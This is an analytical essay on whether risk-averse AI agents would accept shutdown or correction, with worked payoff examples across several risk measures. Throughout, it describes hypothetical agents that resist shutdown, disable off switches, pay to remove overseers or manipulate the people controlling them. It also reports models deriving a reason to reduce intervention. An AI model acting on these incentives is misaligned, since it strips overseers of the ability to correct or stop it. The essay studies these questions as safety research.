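# Would a risk-averse AI agent accept shutdown or correction?

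## Risk aversion, shutdown and the question that joins them

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to some gambles with a higher average. The standard example in economics is householders who buy fire insurance. On average they pay more in premiums than they get back in claims, but they accept this because insurance rules out the worst result. Risk aversion also appears in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. *R2L* (2025) contrasts the ordinary objective, the average return, with risk-sensitive objectives that penalise high variance or catastrophic failure. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues on safety grounds for training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power.

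The obvious safeguard against a misbehaving machine is to switch it off. This requires an overseer, meaning the human or humans able to stop, pause or change the agent, and an agent that doesn't interfere with that ability. It is unclear whether a risk-averse agent would interfere, because its dislike of risk could be a reason to do so or a reason not to.

One prediction is that a risk-averse agent would remove its overseer. The agent cannot be sure when or why a human will step in, and every possible interruption widens the range of results its plan might have. If the agent is willing to give something up to narrow that range, it has a reason to stop the overseer from interfering, even at some sacrifice. Forethought discusses a related worry. An AI that has taken control of the world no longer depends on unpredictable human decisions, so a dislike of variance favours takeover, though only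 very slightly by Forethought's calculation.

The opposite prediction is that the agent welcomes shutdown. Continuing has an uncertain outcome that may be very bad by the agent's own standards, while stopping gives it a known shutdown payoff, the value its objective assigns to being switched off. Any loss from stopping is therefore certain and limited. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives an extreme example, an agent that heads for shutdown as soon as it can because all its rewards are negative except for a reward of zero at shutdown. The payoffs alone produce this behaviour, without risk aversion. In the more ordinary case, where continuing is better on average, risk aversion would have to produce the preference for shutdown.

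### Why an agent might resist, and what it would be resisting

The classic argument that machines will resist shutdown does not refer to risk. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers counteract them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the example of a robot built to win as many chess games as possible. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it acquires the subgoal of preventing that. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it also acquires the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reduced the argument to a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he observed that such a robot has a strong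 incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The robot would have this incentive even without a fear of death or a survival instinct.

The coffee robot's incentive to disable its off switch doesn't depend on risk aversion. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 if nobody interferes, and the overseer stops it a quarter of the time. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and disabling the switch would raise that chance by 0.2. Because the only possible results are coffee and no coffee, a higher chance of the better one is an improvement, however cautious the robot is in the value it puts on each.

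*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises the point by treating the human power to override as an uncontrolled variable. Clark argues that this power lowers the expected attainment of any goal that the agent regards as settled and that does not itself require human welfare. The effect has the same direction under any utility function that rises with attainment, whether or not the agent is risk-averse. Clark says the agent only regrets the override, and has no motive to act against it, unless some way of weakening it would gain the agent more than it would lose.

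Two of Clark's premises matter for a risk-averse agent. The agent expects no useful correction from the override, and its payoff scale starts at zero, where the goal is wholly unattained, so nothing that happens while it runs can be worse than that. Caution starts to affect the choice between continuing and shutting down once continuing can end below the shutdown payoff. A coffee robot faces this possibility if it might scald someone and its objective penalizes scalding.

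Besides switching an agent off, overseers can pause it, retrain it or give it a different goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the name "corrigible" to an agent that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent also does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds. The paper treats shutdown as a crude form of correction, useful as a simple model of the other forms. By default, an agent has the same reason to resist a change of goal as it has to resist shutdown, because its present goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. Omohundro's chess robot would also resist being made to play checkers, since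 it would then play less chess.

Later work often focuses on the narrower shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The ban on causing shutdown complicates the hopeful prediction, because wanting to be switched off does not make an agent corrigible. As Soares and colleagues point out, such an agent might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban, arguing that encouraging shutdown need not be a fault in an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

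### Four ways to be risk-averse

How a risk-averse agent compares carrying on with stopping depends on the rule it uses to value a gamble. Take an agent with a plan that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1, in whatever units its objective counts. Shutdown pays 0. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same zero in their model of a robot that can act at once, switch itself off or defer to a human. The plan's average is

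0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 90 − 20 = 70.

A risk-neutral agent looks only at the average, and it continues.

The classical account of risk aversion still takes an average, but of utilities instead of payoffs. A utility function u assigns a number to each payoff, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If u is concave, each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before, and the agent dislikes spread. Expected utility theory equates risk aversion with this diminishing return, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. A common concave function is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

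u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where a larger α means more caution. With α = 0.01, the prize has utility 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632 and the loss has utility 1 − e^2 ≈ −6.389. The expected utility of the plan is therefore 0.9 × 0.632 + 0.1 × (−6.389) ≈ −0.070.

We can convert that number back into a payoff by finding the plan's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Solving 1 − e^(−0.01c) = −0.070 gives c = −100 × ln(1.070) ≈ −6.8, so the agent considers the plan as bad as a sure loss of 6.8. It therefore prefers shutdown, which has a payoff of 0.

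"Constant" means that the agent's risk aversion does not depend on its wealth. An agent that already holds 1,000 makes the same choice, because the extra 1,000 multiplies the exponential term in both options by the same factor. The size of the stakes does matter. If the payoffs were a hundred times smaller, at 1 and −2, the same agent would value the plan at about 0.696, almost its average of 0.7, and would continue. Lowering α has a similar effect. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) notes that the agent becomes indifferent to risk as α approaches zero.

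CARA utility has an upper bound of 1 but no lower bound. In the running example, the certainty equivalent would never exceed 30.3, however large the prize, and if the loss were 231 instead of 200, the agent would not continue for any prize. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If an expected-utility maximiser turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

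A mean–variance objective directly subtracts a penalty for spread from the average payoff, giving average − λ × variance. The plan's two payoffs lie 30 above and 270 below its average, so its variance is 0.9 × 30² + 0.1 × 270² = 810 + 7,290 = 8,100. With λ = 0.005, the plan is worth 70 − 40.5 = 29.5 and the agent continues. With λ = 0.01, it is worth 70 − 81 = −11 and the agent prefers shutdown. The effect of a given λ depends on the units used for the payoffs. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a version with λ fixed at one half. With that λ, an agent that counted this plan's payoffs in single units would value it at −3,980 and prefer shutdown, while one that counted them in hundreds would value it at 0.295 and continue.

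At small stakes a CARA agent behaves almost exactly like a mean–variance agent with λ = α/2. At these stakes their valuations differ, 29.5 against −6.8, because the plan's bad outcome lies much further from the average than its good one. Variance counts large gains and large losses alike, which can lead a mean–variance agent to make strange choices. A coin flip between 0 and 400 has an average of 200 and a variance of 40,000, so an agent with λ = 0.01 values it at −200. That agent would choose shutdown, valued at 0, over a plan that cannot end worse than shutdown, which no agent with an increasing utility function would do. Clark's argument assumes expected utility, so it does not cover such an agent. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a more refined rule, in which the value of a gamble depends on its skewness as well as its mean and standard deviation.

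Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff over the worst given share of outcomes. In the notation of *R2L*,

CVaR_τ = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ F⁻¹(u) du,

where τ is the share and F⁻¹(u) is the payoff at quantile u, counting up from the worst. The worst 10% of the plan's outcomes consists entirely of the loss, so the CVaR at 10% is −200, and no improvement in the prize would move it. Over the worst 20%, half the outcomes are losses and half are gains, which makes −50. Over the worst 30% the figure reaches 0. A still more cautious rule considers only the single worst possible outcome. It also gives −200 here, and it would go on giving −200 if the chance of the loss fell to one in a million, whereas the CVaR at 10% would climb almost to 100.

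Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013, changes the weight on outcomes instead of their value. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts from the utility of the worst. It then adds each improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 upwards.

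If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, the agent gives disproportionately little weight to benefits that arrive in only some cases. Let r(p) = p², and let utility equal payoff, so that all the agent's caution comes from r. The plan pays at least −200, and with probability 0.9 it pays 300 more. Its value is −200 + 0.9² × 300 = −200 + 243 = 43, so the agent continues.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between a concave u and a convex r with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but will not give up a guaranteed cup without a very good prospect. The two drinkers are indistinguishable under a theory that puts all risk aversion into the utility function. An agent can also have both traits.

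Designers of reinforcement-learning systems can choose among several of these rules. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) sets the plain average, CVaR, mean–variance and entropic risk (the certainty equivalent under CARA utility) side by side as members of one mathematical family. The choice of rule and of its setting decides what the agent does with the running example:

| Rule | Setting | Value of the plan | Choice against shutdown at 0 | Setting at which the choice flips |
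|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 | continue | none |
| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | −6.8 | shutdown | α ≈ 0.0093 |
| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | −11 | shutdown | λ ≈ 0.0086 |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −200 | shutdown | worst 30% |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 | continue | r(p) ≈ p^3.85 |

The CARA agent is close to the threshold where its choice changes. With α = 0.009, it would continue even though it would still be risk-averse by any ordinary standard.

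### Risk-averse in which quantity

Each of these rules applies to some quantity, and an agent can be risk-averse about one quantity but not another. Forethought gives the example of hedge-fund traders. Most are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers structure their pay so that they are closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. An AI might likewise be risk-averse about its own reward, the resources it controls or how well things go for the humans it serves.

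An AI that is risk-averse in one quantity is sometimes risk-averse in another. If an AI cares only about making paperclips, and each dollar always buys one more paperclip, then it has the same attitude to risk in dollars as in paperclips. But Forethought warns that an AI trained to be risk-averse in "points", a score its developers control, might also care about paperclips in a way that leaves it close to risk-neutral in real resources. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the relevant quantity is the human's utility, which the robot aims to maximise but is uncertain about.

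In the running example, whether the agent accepts shutdown can depend on whose payoff its utility function measures. Suppose the 100 and the −200 measure the benefit to a human user, while the operator pays the agent 10 for carrying out the plan, whatever the outcome, and nothing if a shutdown comes first. An agent with CARA utility over the user's benefit, at α = 0.01, values the plan at −6.8 and prefers shutdown. An agent with the same utility function over its own pay prefers a sure 10 to 0, so it continues.

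## The overseer as a source of random interruption

Suppose the overseer presses the switch with probability q, whatever the agent does or plans. This case most favours the prediction that a risk-averse agent will resist, because the press, like a power cut, carries no information about the plan. Overseers whose decision depends on the plan's merit need a different analysis.

Let continuation, the uncertain outcome the agent gets if nobody stops it, have mean μ and variance σ², and let s be the shutdown payoff. The agent gets s with probability q and the continuation with probability 1 − q, so its average payoff is qs + (1 − q)μ. The average of the squared payoff is qs² + (1 − q)(σ² + μ²). Subtracting the square of the average payoff leaves the variance:

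variance = (1 − q)σ² + q(1 − q)(μ − s)².

The first term is the plan's own spread, which now matters only when the overseer does not press. The second comes from the gap between being stopped and carrying on. Without an overseer the variance is σ², so the overseer changes it by q[(1 − q)(μ − s)² − σ²]. The overseer therefore adds variance only if

(1 − q)(μ − s)² > σ².

For the plan in the running example, μ = 70, σ² = 8,100 and s = 0. With q = 0.2, the overseer lowers the variance from 8,100 to 0.8 × 8,100 + 0.16 × 4,900 = 6,480 + 784 = 7,264. No value of q would raise it, because an overseer can add variance only if the plan's advantage over shutdown, here 70, is larger than the plan's standard deviation, here 90.

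If the agent were instead certain to receive 70, the same overseer would raise the variance from zero to 784. The added variance is greatest at q = 0.5 and falls back to zero at q = 1. An agent that wanted only a predictable outcome would therefore do equally well by guaranteeing the press or by preventing it.

### Expected utility and the random switch

An agent that maximises expected utility does not respond to variance as such. With a working switch, its expected utility is

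q × u(s) + (1 − q) × E[u(continuation)],

a weighted average of the utility of shutdown and the expected utility of continuing. Disabling the switch puts all the weight on continuing, which gains the agent q × (E[u(continuation)] − u(s)). The gain is positive only if the certainty equivalent of continuation is greater than s. The press probability affects the size of the gain but not its sign, and there is no extra charge for not knowing which of the two will happen.

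This follows from the axioms behind expected utility. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) lists among them a dominance axiom for compound lotteries. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers whichever of two lotteries over A and B has the higher chance of A. An agent that prefers continuing therefore wants q to be as low as possible, and one that prefers shutdown wants it as high as possible.

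The CARA agent with α = 0.01 is of the second kind. If nobody can interrupt, it values the plan the same as a sure loss of 6.8. With q = 0.2, its expected utility rises from −0.070 to 0.8 × (−0.070) = −0.056, which is equivalent to a sure loss of 5.4, so a random overseer makes it slightly better off. For a risk-neutral agent, the same overseer lowers the average payoff from 70 to 56, and the agent would disable the switch if doing so reduced its payoff by less than 14.

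Still, neither agent does better by deferring to a random overseer than by choosing for itself whether to act or switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about the robot in their model. Suppose the robot treats the human as a chance event, which they compare to lightning, that lets its action go ahead with probability p regardless of the action's value U. Deferring is then worth pU, which is never more than the larger of U (the value of acting) and 0 (the value of switching itself off), and equals it only if p is 0 or 1, or if U is 0. By the same reasoning, the CARA agent would rather switch itself off, which is worth 0, than wait for a random press, which is worth −5.4.

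The remaining rules do not take a weighted average of utilities, and agents that follow them can dislike the randomness itself. For a mean–variance agent, the value of leaving the switch alone is

qs + (1 − q)(μ − λσ²) − λq(1 − q)(μ − s)².

The first two terms are the weighted average, and the last is a charge for not knowing whether the press will come. With λ = 0.01 the plan is worth −11 and shutdown 0, but the mixture is worth 0.8 × (−11) − 7.84 = −16.6, less than either. CVaR and risk-weighted expected utility can give the same pattern, as the table shows for q = 0.2:

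| Rule | Setting | Switch disabled | Switch working | Agent switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 | 56 | 0 |
| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | −6.8 | −5.4 | 0 |
| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | −11 | −16.6 | 0 |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −200 | −160 | 0 |
| CVaR | worst 30% | 0 | −46.7 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 | 21.1 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p⁴ | −3.2 | −29.8 | 0 |

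The agent with r(p) = p⁴ prefers being off to running. But if it can't switch itself off, it will disable the overseer's switch, because it prefers a plan it dislikes to the uncertainty of a possible interruption. The mean–variance agent would do the same. No expected-utility agent can have these preferences, because they violate the dominance axiom. Under these two rules, whether the agent leaves the switch alone therefore depends on whether it can choose shutdown for itself, as well as on whether it prefers shutdown to continuing.

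### What each agent would pay to disable the switch

The prediction of resistance is strongest when continuation has no risk of its own. Suppose continuation yields a certain 100, with s = 0 and q = 0.02. The overseer is then the only source of uncertainty, and every agent discussed here would prefer to have the switch disabled. The most an agent would give up to disable it is the difference between 100 and the value it puts on a 98% chance of 100.

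For a risk-neutral agent that value is 98, so it would give up 2. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01, the average of e^(−αx) is 0.98 × e^(−1) + 0.02 ≈ 0.3805. The certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.3805) ≈ 96.6, so the agent would give up about 3.4. With α = 0.05 it would give up 27.5. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 0.98² × 100 ≈ 96.0, so it would give up 4.0.

An agent that judges its options by the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes would give up much more to avoid interruption. Its worst 10% consists of the 2% of cases in which the overseer presses and another 8% in which it gets 100. These average (2 × 0 + 8 × 100)/10 = 80, so the agent would give up 20.

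In general, if the agent considers only the worst share α′ of cases, and q is no larger than α′, presses make up a fraction q/α′ of those cases. The agent therefore gives up 1/α′ times as much as a risk-neutral agent would. It would give up 40 if it considered the worst 5% of cases, and the full 100 if it considered the worst 2%.

*Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) expresses CVaR as the lowest average payoff an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities, if it may multiply each of them by at most 1/α′. Here the adversary raises the chance of a press from 2% to 20%, and the average falls to 80. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), which also uses the worst 10%, the adversary raises the probability of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1. It could do the same to the probability of the loss in the running example, which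 is why this rule gives −200 there.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to decisions made over many steps. The product of the factors the adversary applies along any path may not exceed 1/α′. If it uses the full factor of ten on one step, it cannot make later steps on that path worse. An agent that minimises the CVaR of its total cost therefore also protects itself against a limited error in its model of the world.

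Risk aversion thus has opposite effects in the two examples. When continuing is risky, more caution lowers its value relative to shutdown, which can remove the agent's motive to resist. But if continuing is safe and the overseer is the only source of risk, more caution increases the amount of its own payoff the agent would give up to be rid of the overseer. The agent would stop resisting if resistance reduced its payoff by more than that amount.

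### Planning against an adversary

The CARA agent also behaves as if it had an opponent, but this opponent faces a charge instead of a fixed limit. Hamel gives the identity, which in terms of payoffs reads

certainty equivalent = minimum over Q of {average payoff under Q + (1/α) × D(Q‖P)}.

P is the agent's actual probability distribution, and Q is the one the adversary replaces it with. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when the two are the same. The adversary tries to make the average payoff low, but any departure from P adds a penalty to the total it is minimising. A larger α makes this penalty smaller.

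The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each payoff x by e^(−αx) and rescaling the results to sum to one. Kim and Sreenath (2026) call this exponential tilting in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. When continuing pays a sure 100, the press keeps its weight of 0.02, while the weight on continuing shrinks to 0.98 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.3605. The tilted probability of a press is then 0.02/0.3805 ≈ 5.3%.

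The CARA agent therefore acts as if the press probability were 5.3% instead of 2%. This makes the average payoff 94.7, or 5.3 below the guaranteed 100. The relative entropy between the two distributions is about 0.0188, so the adversary's penalty is 1.9. Subtracting this from 5.3 gives 3.4, the amount the agent would give up to disable the switch.

The charge also explains why the adversary raises the probability of a press only to 5.3%. Making the press certain would incur a charge of 100 × ln(50) ≈ 391 and lower the average payoff by only 98. Kim and Sreenath observe more generally that an adversary with a small enough relative-entropy budget cannot move all the probability to the worst outcome. If an agent considers only the worst possible outcome, its adversary has no such limit.

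Tilting can make a press look less likely. It raises the probability of outcomes worse than the certainty equivalent of the whole gamble and lowers the probability of better ones. In the running example with q = 0.2, the adversary raises the probability of the loss of 200 from 8% to 56% but lowers that of a press from 20% to 18.9%, because a press is better for this agent than the certainty equivalent.

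Control engineers derived the same equivalence for controllers that must keep a system on course despite disturbances. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) uses a duality from Dai Pra and colleagues (1996) to turn a controller with exponential risk sensitivity into a risk-neutral player in a game with a relative-entropy penalty. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) proves a similar result for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear responses and quadratic costs. The risk-sensitive controller chooses the same policy it would choose against an adversary who is penalized for injecting disturbances. As the risk-sensitivity parameter θ grows, the penalty weakens and the adversary injects stronger disturbances.

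The equivalence concerns the agent's choices, not its beliefs. The agent may know that the press probability is 2%, and it doesn't need to believe that it has an enemy. But the equivalence does mean that training for robustness can produce the same choices as training for risk aversion. Kim and Sreenath train agents to perform well under the worst dynamics within a set distance of those seen in training. If the chance of interruption is part of those dynamics, and interruption lowers the agent's return, we should expect such an agent to plan as though interruptions were more common than they are.

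### Where the mean–variance rule breaks down

Mean–variance agents have no adversary of this kind because their objective fails one of the conditions Hamel gives for representing a measure of risk this way. That condition is monotonicity, which requires that if one gamble pays at least as much as another whatever happens, it must not count as riskier.

Suppose an agent with λ = 0.6 has the same 98% chance of 100. The average is 98 and the variance is 0.98 × 0.02 × 100² = 196, so the agent values the gamble at 98 − 0.6 × 196 = −19.6. It therefore prefers certain shutdown, at 0, to a gamble that never yields less and yields 100 more 98% of the time. This violates dominance, as did the earlier choice of shutdown over a coin flip between 0 and 400. If the overseer interrupted only 1% of the time, the agent would value the gamble at 99 − 0.6 × 99 = 39.6 and choose to run.

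This should not be counted as willingness to be switched off, because the same defect makes the agent accept shutdown eagerly with one set of options and resist it excessively with another. If the agent can disable the switch without giving anything up, it gets a sure 100, which it prefers to both alternatives. If its only choices are to disable the switch or leave it alone, it would give up as much as 119.6 to disable it. It would then be accepting a sure loss of almost 20 to avoid a gamble in which it could not lose anything.

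Economists have known about this for decades. Johnstone and Lindley trace it to the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch, who argued in 1969 that preferences over means and variances are absurd. In their example, one lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, and another pays 45 or −5. The second is obviously better, but it has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625, while the first has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. An agent with λ = 0.025 is therefore indifferent between them, and a more cautious agent prefers the first.

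They argue that Borch went too far in claiming that mean–variance preferences cannot exist. They explain that if the utility function is quadratic, such as u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility depends only on the mean and variance of every gamble. But that function rises up to x = a and then falls, so an agent that has it regards payoffs above a as progressively worse. Quadratic utility therefore makes mean–variance preferences consistent with expected utility only by giving up the assumption that more is better.

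*Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest correction to the rule under which adding a positive amount to a gamble never lowers its value. In effect, the agent values the gamble as if it could throw away part of its winnings. With λ = 0.6, the agent gets the highest value from the 98% chance of 100 by capping the payoff at 41.7. The value becomes 0.98 × 41.7 − 0.6 × 0.0196 × 41.7² ≈ 20.4, which removes the agent's absurd preference for shutdown over the gamble. The agent still has a very strong motive to resist, since it would give up as much as 79.6 to disable the switch.

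### Override as a cost: *The Veto Variable*

The random overseer resembles the one in *The Veto Variable*, where Clark argues that human override hinders any settled goal. Clark's humans may intervene out of caution, mercy, boredom or fear, and the agent cannot fully predict which. A "settled" agent learns nothing useful from their interventions and does not expect them to catch its mistakes.

Clark writes the expected loss from the override as d = vL, where v is the probability that humans intervene and L is the expected loss if they do. In the notation used here, v is q and L is μ − s. When continuing is certain to yield 100 and the chance of a press is 2%, d is 2, which is also the most a risk-neutral agent would give up to avoid the override. In the running example with q = 0.2, d is 14.

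Clark holds that d stays positive under any utility function that rises with attainment, but in the running example this depends on how one measures the loss. Adding 200 to every payoff keeps them all at or above Clark's zero. The agent has then made 200 paperclips, which it keeps if it is switched off. If it continues, it ends with 300 with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, so stopping lowers the expected total by 70. Yet the CARA agent with α = 0.01 values continuing only as much as a certain 193.2 paperclips, less than the 200 it already has, so a higher chance of intervention makes it better off. This is true even though its goal is settled and it assumes the overseer corrects nothing.

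The claim still holds if L is a loss of expected utility, and Clark expresses these quantities in utility. But then the claim applies only to agents that already prefer continuing to being stopped. Clark concedes that the claim is "nearly analytic" once its conditions are added.

A positive d still does not tell us what the agent will do. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them or their power to intervene. The net gain from a response over complying is

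R = (chance of success × discount recovered) − cost − (chance of provoking intervention × extra loss).

If the agent removes humanity, it loses what humans supply, such as power, hardware and maintenance. When that loss exceeds d, a risk-neutral agent is worse off removing humanity even if doing so takes no resources and is certain to succeed. Clark notes that this dependence protects humanity as a whole better than it protects the overseers, because locking out a few operators would not necessarily interrupt the supplies.

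The calculation is risk-neutral. Clark suggests, without proving it, that risk aversion would make resistance less attractive, because the agent would give more weight to the danger of a failed attempt. The losses calculated above show that risk aversion need not have this effect. If the agent gets 100 unless there is a press, and the chance of a press is 2%, a sure loss of 2 is enough to deter a risk-neutral agent from removing the overseer. It takes a sure loss of 3.4 to deter the CARA agent, and 20 to deter the agent that judges by its worst 10% of outcomes.

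Clark's suggestion is more likely to hold when the attempt to resist may fail. Suppose that failure always leads to shutdown at 0 and that the attempt doesn't otherwise change the payoff. Every expected-utility agent that prefers 100 to 0 then tries only if its chance of success is above 98%, since a lower chance would make shutdown more likely. If the attempt lowers the payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds, the risk-neutral agent needs a 99% chance of success and the CARA agent only 98.6%, so caution makes resistance more attractive. If the attempt doesn't lower the payoff but failure is punished with a payoff of −100, the risk-neutral agent again needs 99%, while the CARA agent needs 99.5%. Of these examples, caution favours compliance only in the last, where a failed attempt ends much worse than an ordinary shutdown.

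The worry also applies to goals that require human welfare. Clark argues that such a goal rules out destroying humanity but may permit manipulating the people who control the switch. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare and counts only the harm to the manipulated overseers, that harm is tiny relative to the total. Clark puts the overseers at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people. The result depends on how the agent aggregates welfare, and it fails if the agent values everyone's control over it or expects enough useful correction from its overseers.

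Clark also tested whether AI models would reach the argument by themselves. Eight frontier models from different developers were given its premises in neutral wording. The premises were that an agent has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, that humans can override the agent throughout, and that their overrides have no corrective value. In the main experiment, six of the eight models derived the whole argument in most of their answers. Of 79 answers, 76 stated that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected attainment of its goal, and 60 stated without hedging that the agent has a reason to reduce the possibility of intervention. Because the premises described interventions as worthless to the agent, the experiment shows that models can draw the conclusion, but not whether any of them regards its own overseers that way.

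Hardware failure, competing agents and resource shortages discount a goal in the same way as human override, and Clark does not claim that override is the largest of these discounts. A random press and a power cut are interchangeable in the formulas above if they have the same probability and leave the agent with the same payoff. Overseers differ from the other risks, according to Clark, because the agent can influence them as well as guard against them, and because it depends on them for its supplies and mandate.

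## What being switched off is worth to the agent

Being switched off by the overseer is as bad for an agent as a power cut only if both leave it with the same payoff. Its attitude to the overseer therefore depends on the shutdown payoff, s. In the running example, the CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the plan at −6.8, so it prefers shutdown if s = 0. If s = −50, it prefers to continue, although neither the plan nor its attitude to risk has changed.

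An agent prefers to be switched off when s, the value it puts on being off, is higher than the value it puts on the plan. At s = −50, the risk-neutral agent (which values the plan at 70), the mean–variance agent with λ = 0.01 (−11) and the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² (43) all continue. The agent that judges the plan by its worst 10% of outcomes values it at −200, so it still prefers to be off.

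### Insurance, or the worst outcome

Shutdown can serve the agent as insurance. By taking 0 instead of the plan, the agent gives up 70 on average to rule out the loss of 200. The CARA agent would give up as much as 76.8, the gap between the plan's average and the value it puts on the plan, so it accepts shutdown. At s = −50 it would have to give up 120, which is too much for this agent but not for a sufficiently cautious one. Setting the expected utility of the plan equal to the utility of −50 gives e^(150α) = 9, so an agent with α above about 0.0146 prefers even this shutdown to the plan.

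The insurance stops working once s is below everything the plan can lead to. At s = −250, no amount of caution makes the agent prefer shutdown, because an expected-utility agent never values a gamble below its worst outcome. The press itself is now the disaster, and the agent can insure against it by disabling the switch. Suppose the overseer presses 2% of the time, whatever the agent does. The most each agent would give up to disable the switch is then:

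| Shutdown payoff s | Risk-neutral agent | CARA agent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| −50 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| −100 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| −150 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| −250 | 6.4 | 18.9 |

The negative figure means that the CARA agent would pay a little to keep the switch working. Caution reduces the motive to resist in the first three rows and increases it in the last two. The two agents would pay the same at s ≈ −111, which is far worse than what the plan yields 90% of the time but much better than the loss of 200. So caution can strengthen resistance even when shutdown is not the worst possible outcome, as long as shutdown is much worse than what the agent usually gets.

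Extreme caution can reverse this again. At s = −150, an agent with α above about 0.046 gives so much weight to the loss of 200 that it prefers to be off. This reversal does not happen at s = −250.

### Zero by convention

In reinforcement learning, the shutdown payoff s is often 0 because of a convention for adding up rewards that is unrelated to shutdown. Some tasks, such as a game, come in episodes that end, while others go on without limit. To cover both with one formula for total reward, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of 0 at every step. A run with rewards 1, 1, 1 then has the same total as the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, .... The value of this state is always 0, so s is 0 if designers model shutdown as the end of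 an episode.

Immediate shutdown gives the agent a total reward of 0, and whether that is good or bad depends on the rewards it would get by running. Suppose a task takes ten steps and each step gives a reward of +1. Stopping after k steps gives a total of k, so immediate shutdown gives the lowest possible total. If each step gives −1 instead, immediate shutdown gives the highest. An agent whose utility rises with its total reward will resist shutdown in the first case and welcome it in the second, however risk-averse it is.

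The second task differs from the first only in that every reward the agent gets while running is lower by 2. The rewards after shutdown are still zero. If the agent also received −2 for each step it missed, shutdown would be worth −20 and running −10, so the agent would prefer running by the same margin as before. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step, so the agent's choices don't change. Two of the chapter's exercises cover this difference between tasks that end and tasks that don't.

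Designers use both positive and negative rewards. The chapter describes a maze in which the agent receives −1 for every step, so that it learns to escape quickly. It also gives two ways to reward an agent for balancing a pole on a moving cart: +1 for every step until the pole falls, or −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, with discounting. Either way, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

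The two versions give the agent different incentives if we add an off switch that leads to the absorbing state. In the first, being off is exactly as bad as dropping the pole, since both end the rewards, so the agent resists shutdown. In the second, an agent that is off can never drop the pole again, so it gets 0, the best total available, and has no reason to resist. A designer who treats the two versions as interchangeable has chosen between these outcomes without realizing it.

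A small reward for each step can also stop an agent from accepting shutdown out of risk aversion. If the plan in the running example takes ten steps and the designers add 1 for each, the CARA agent's value for the plan rises by exactly 10, from −6.8 to 3.2. Shutdown is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to continue.

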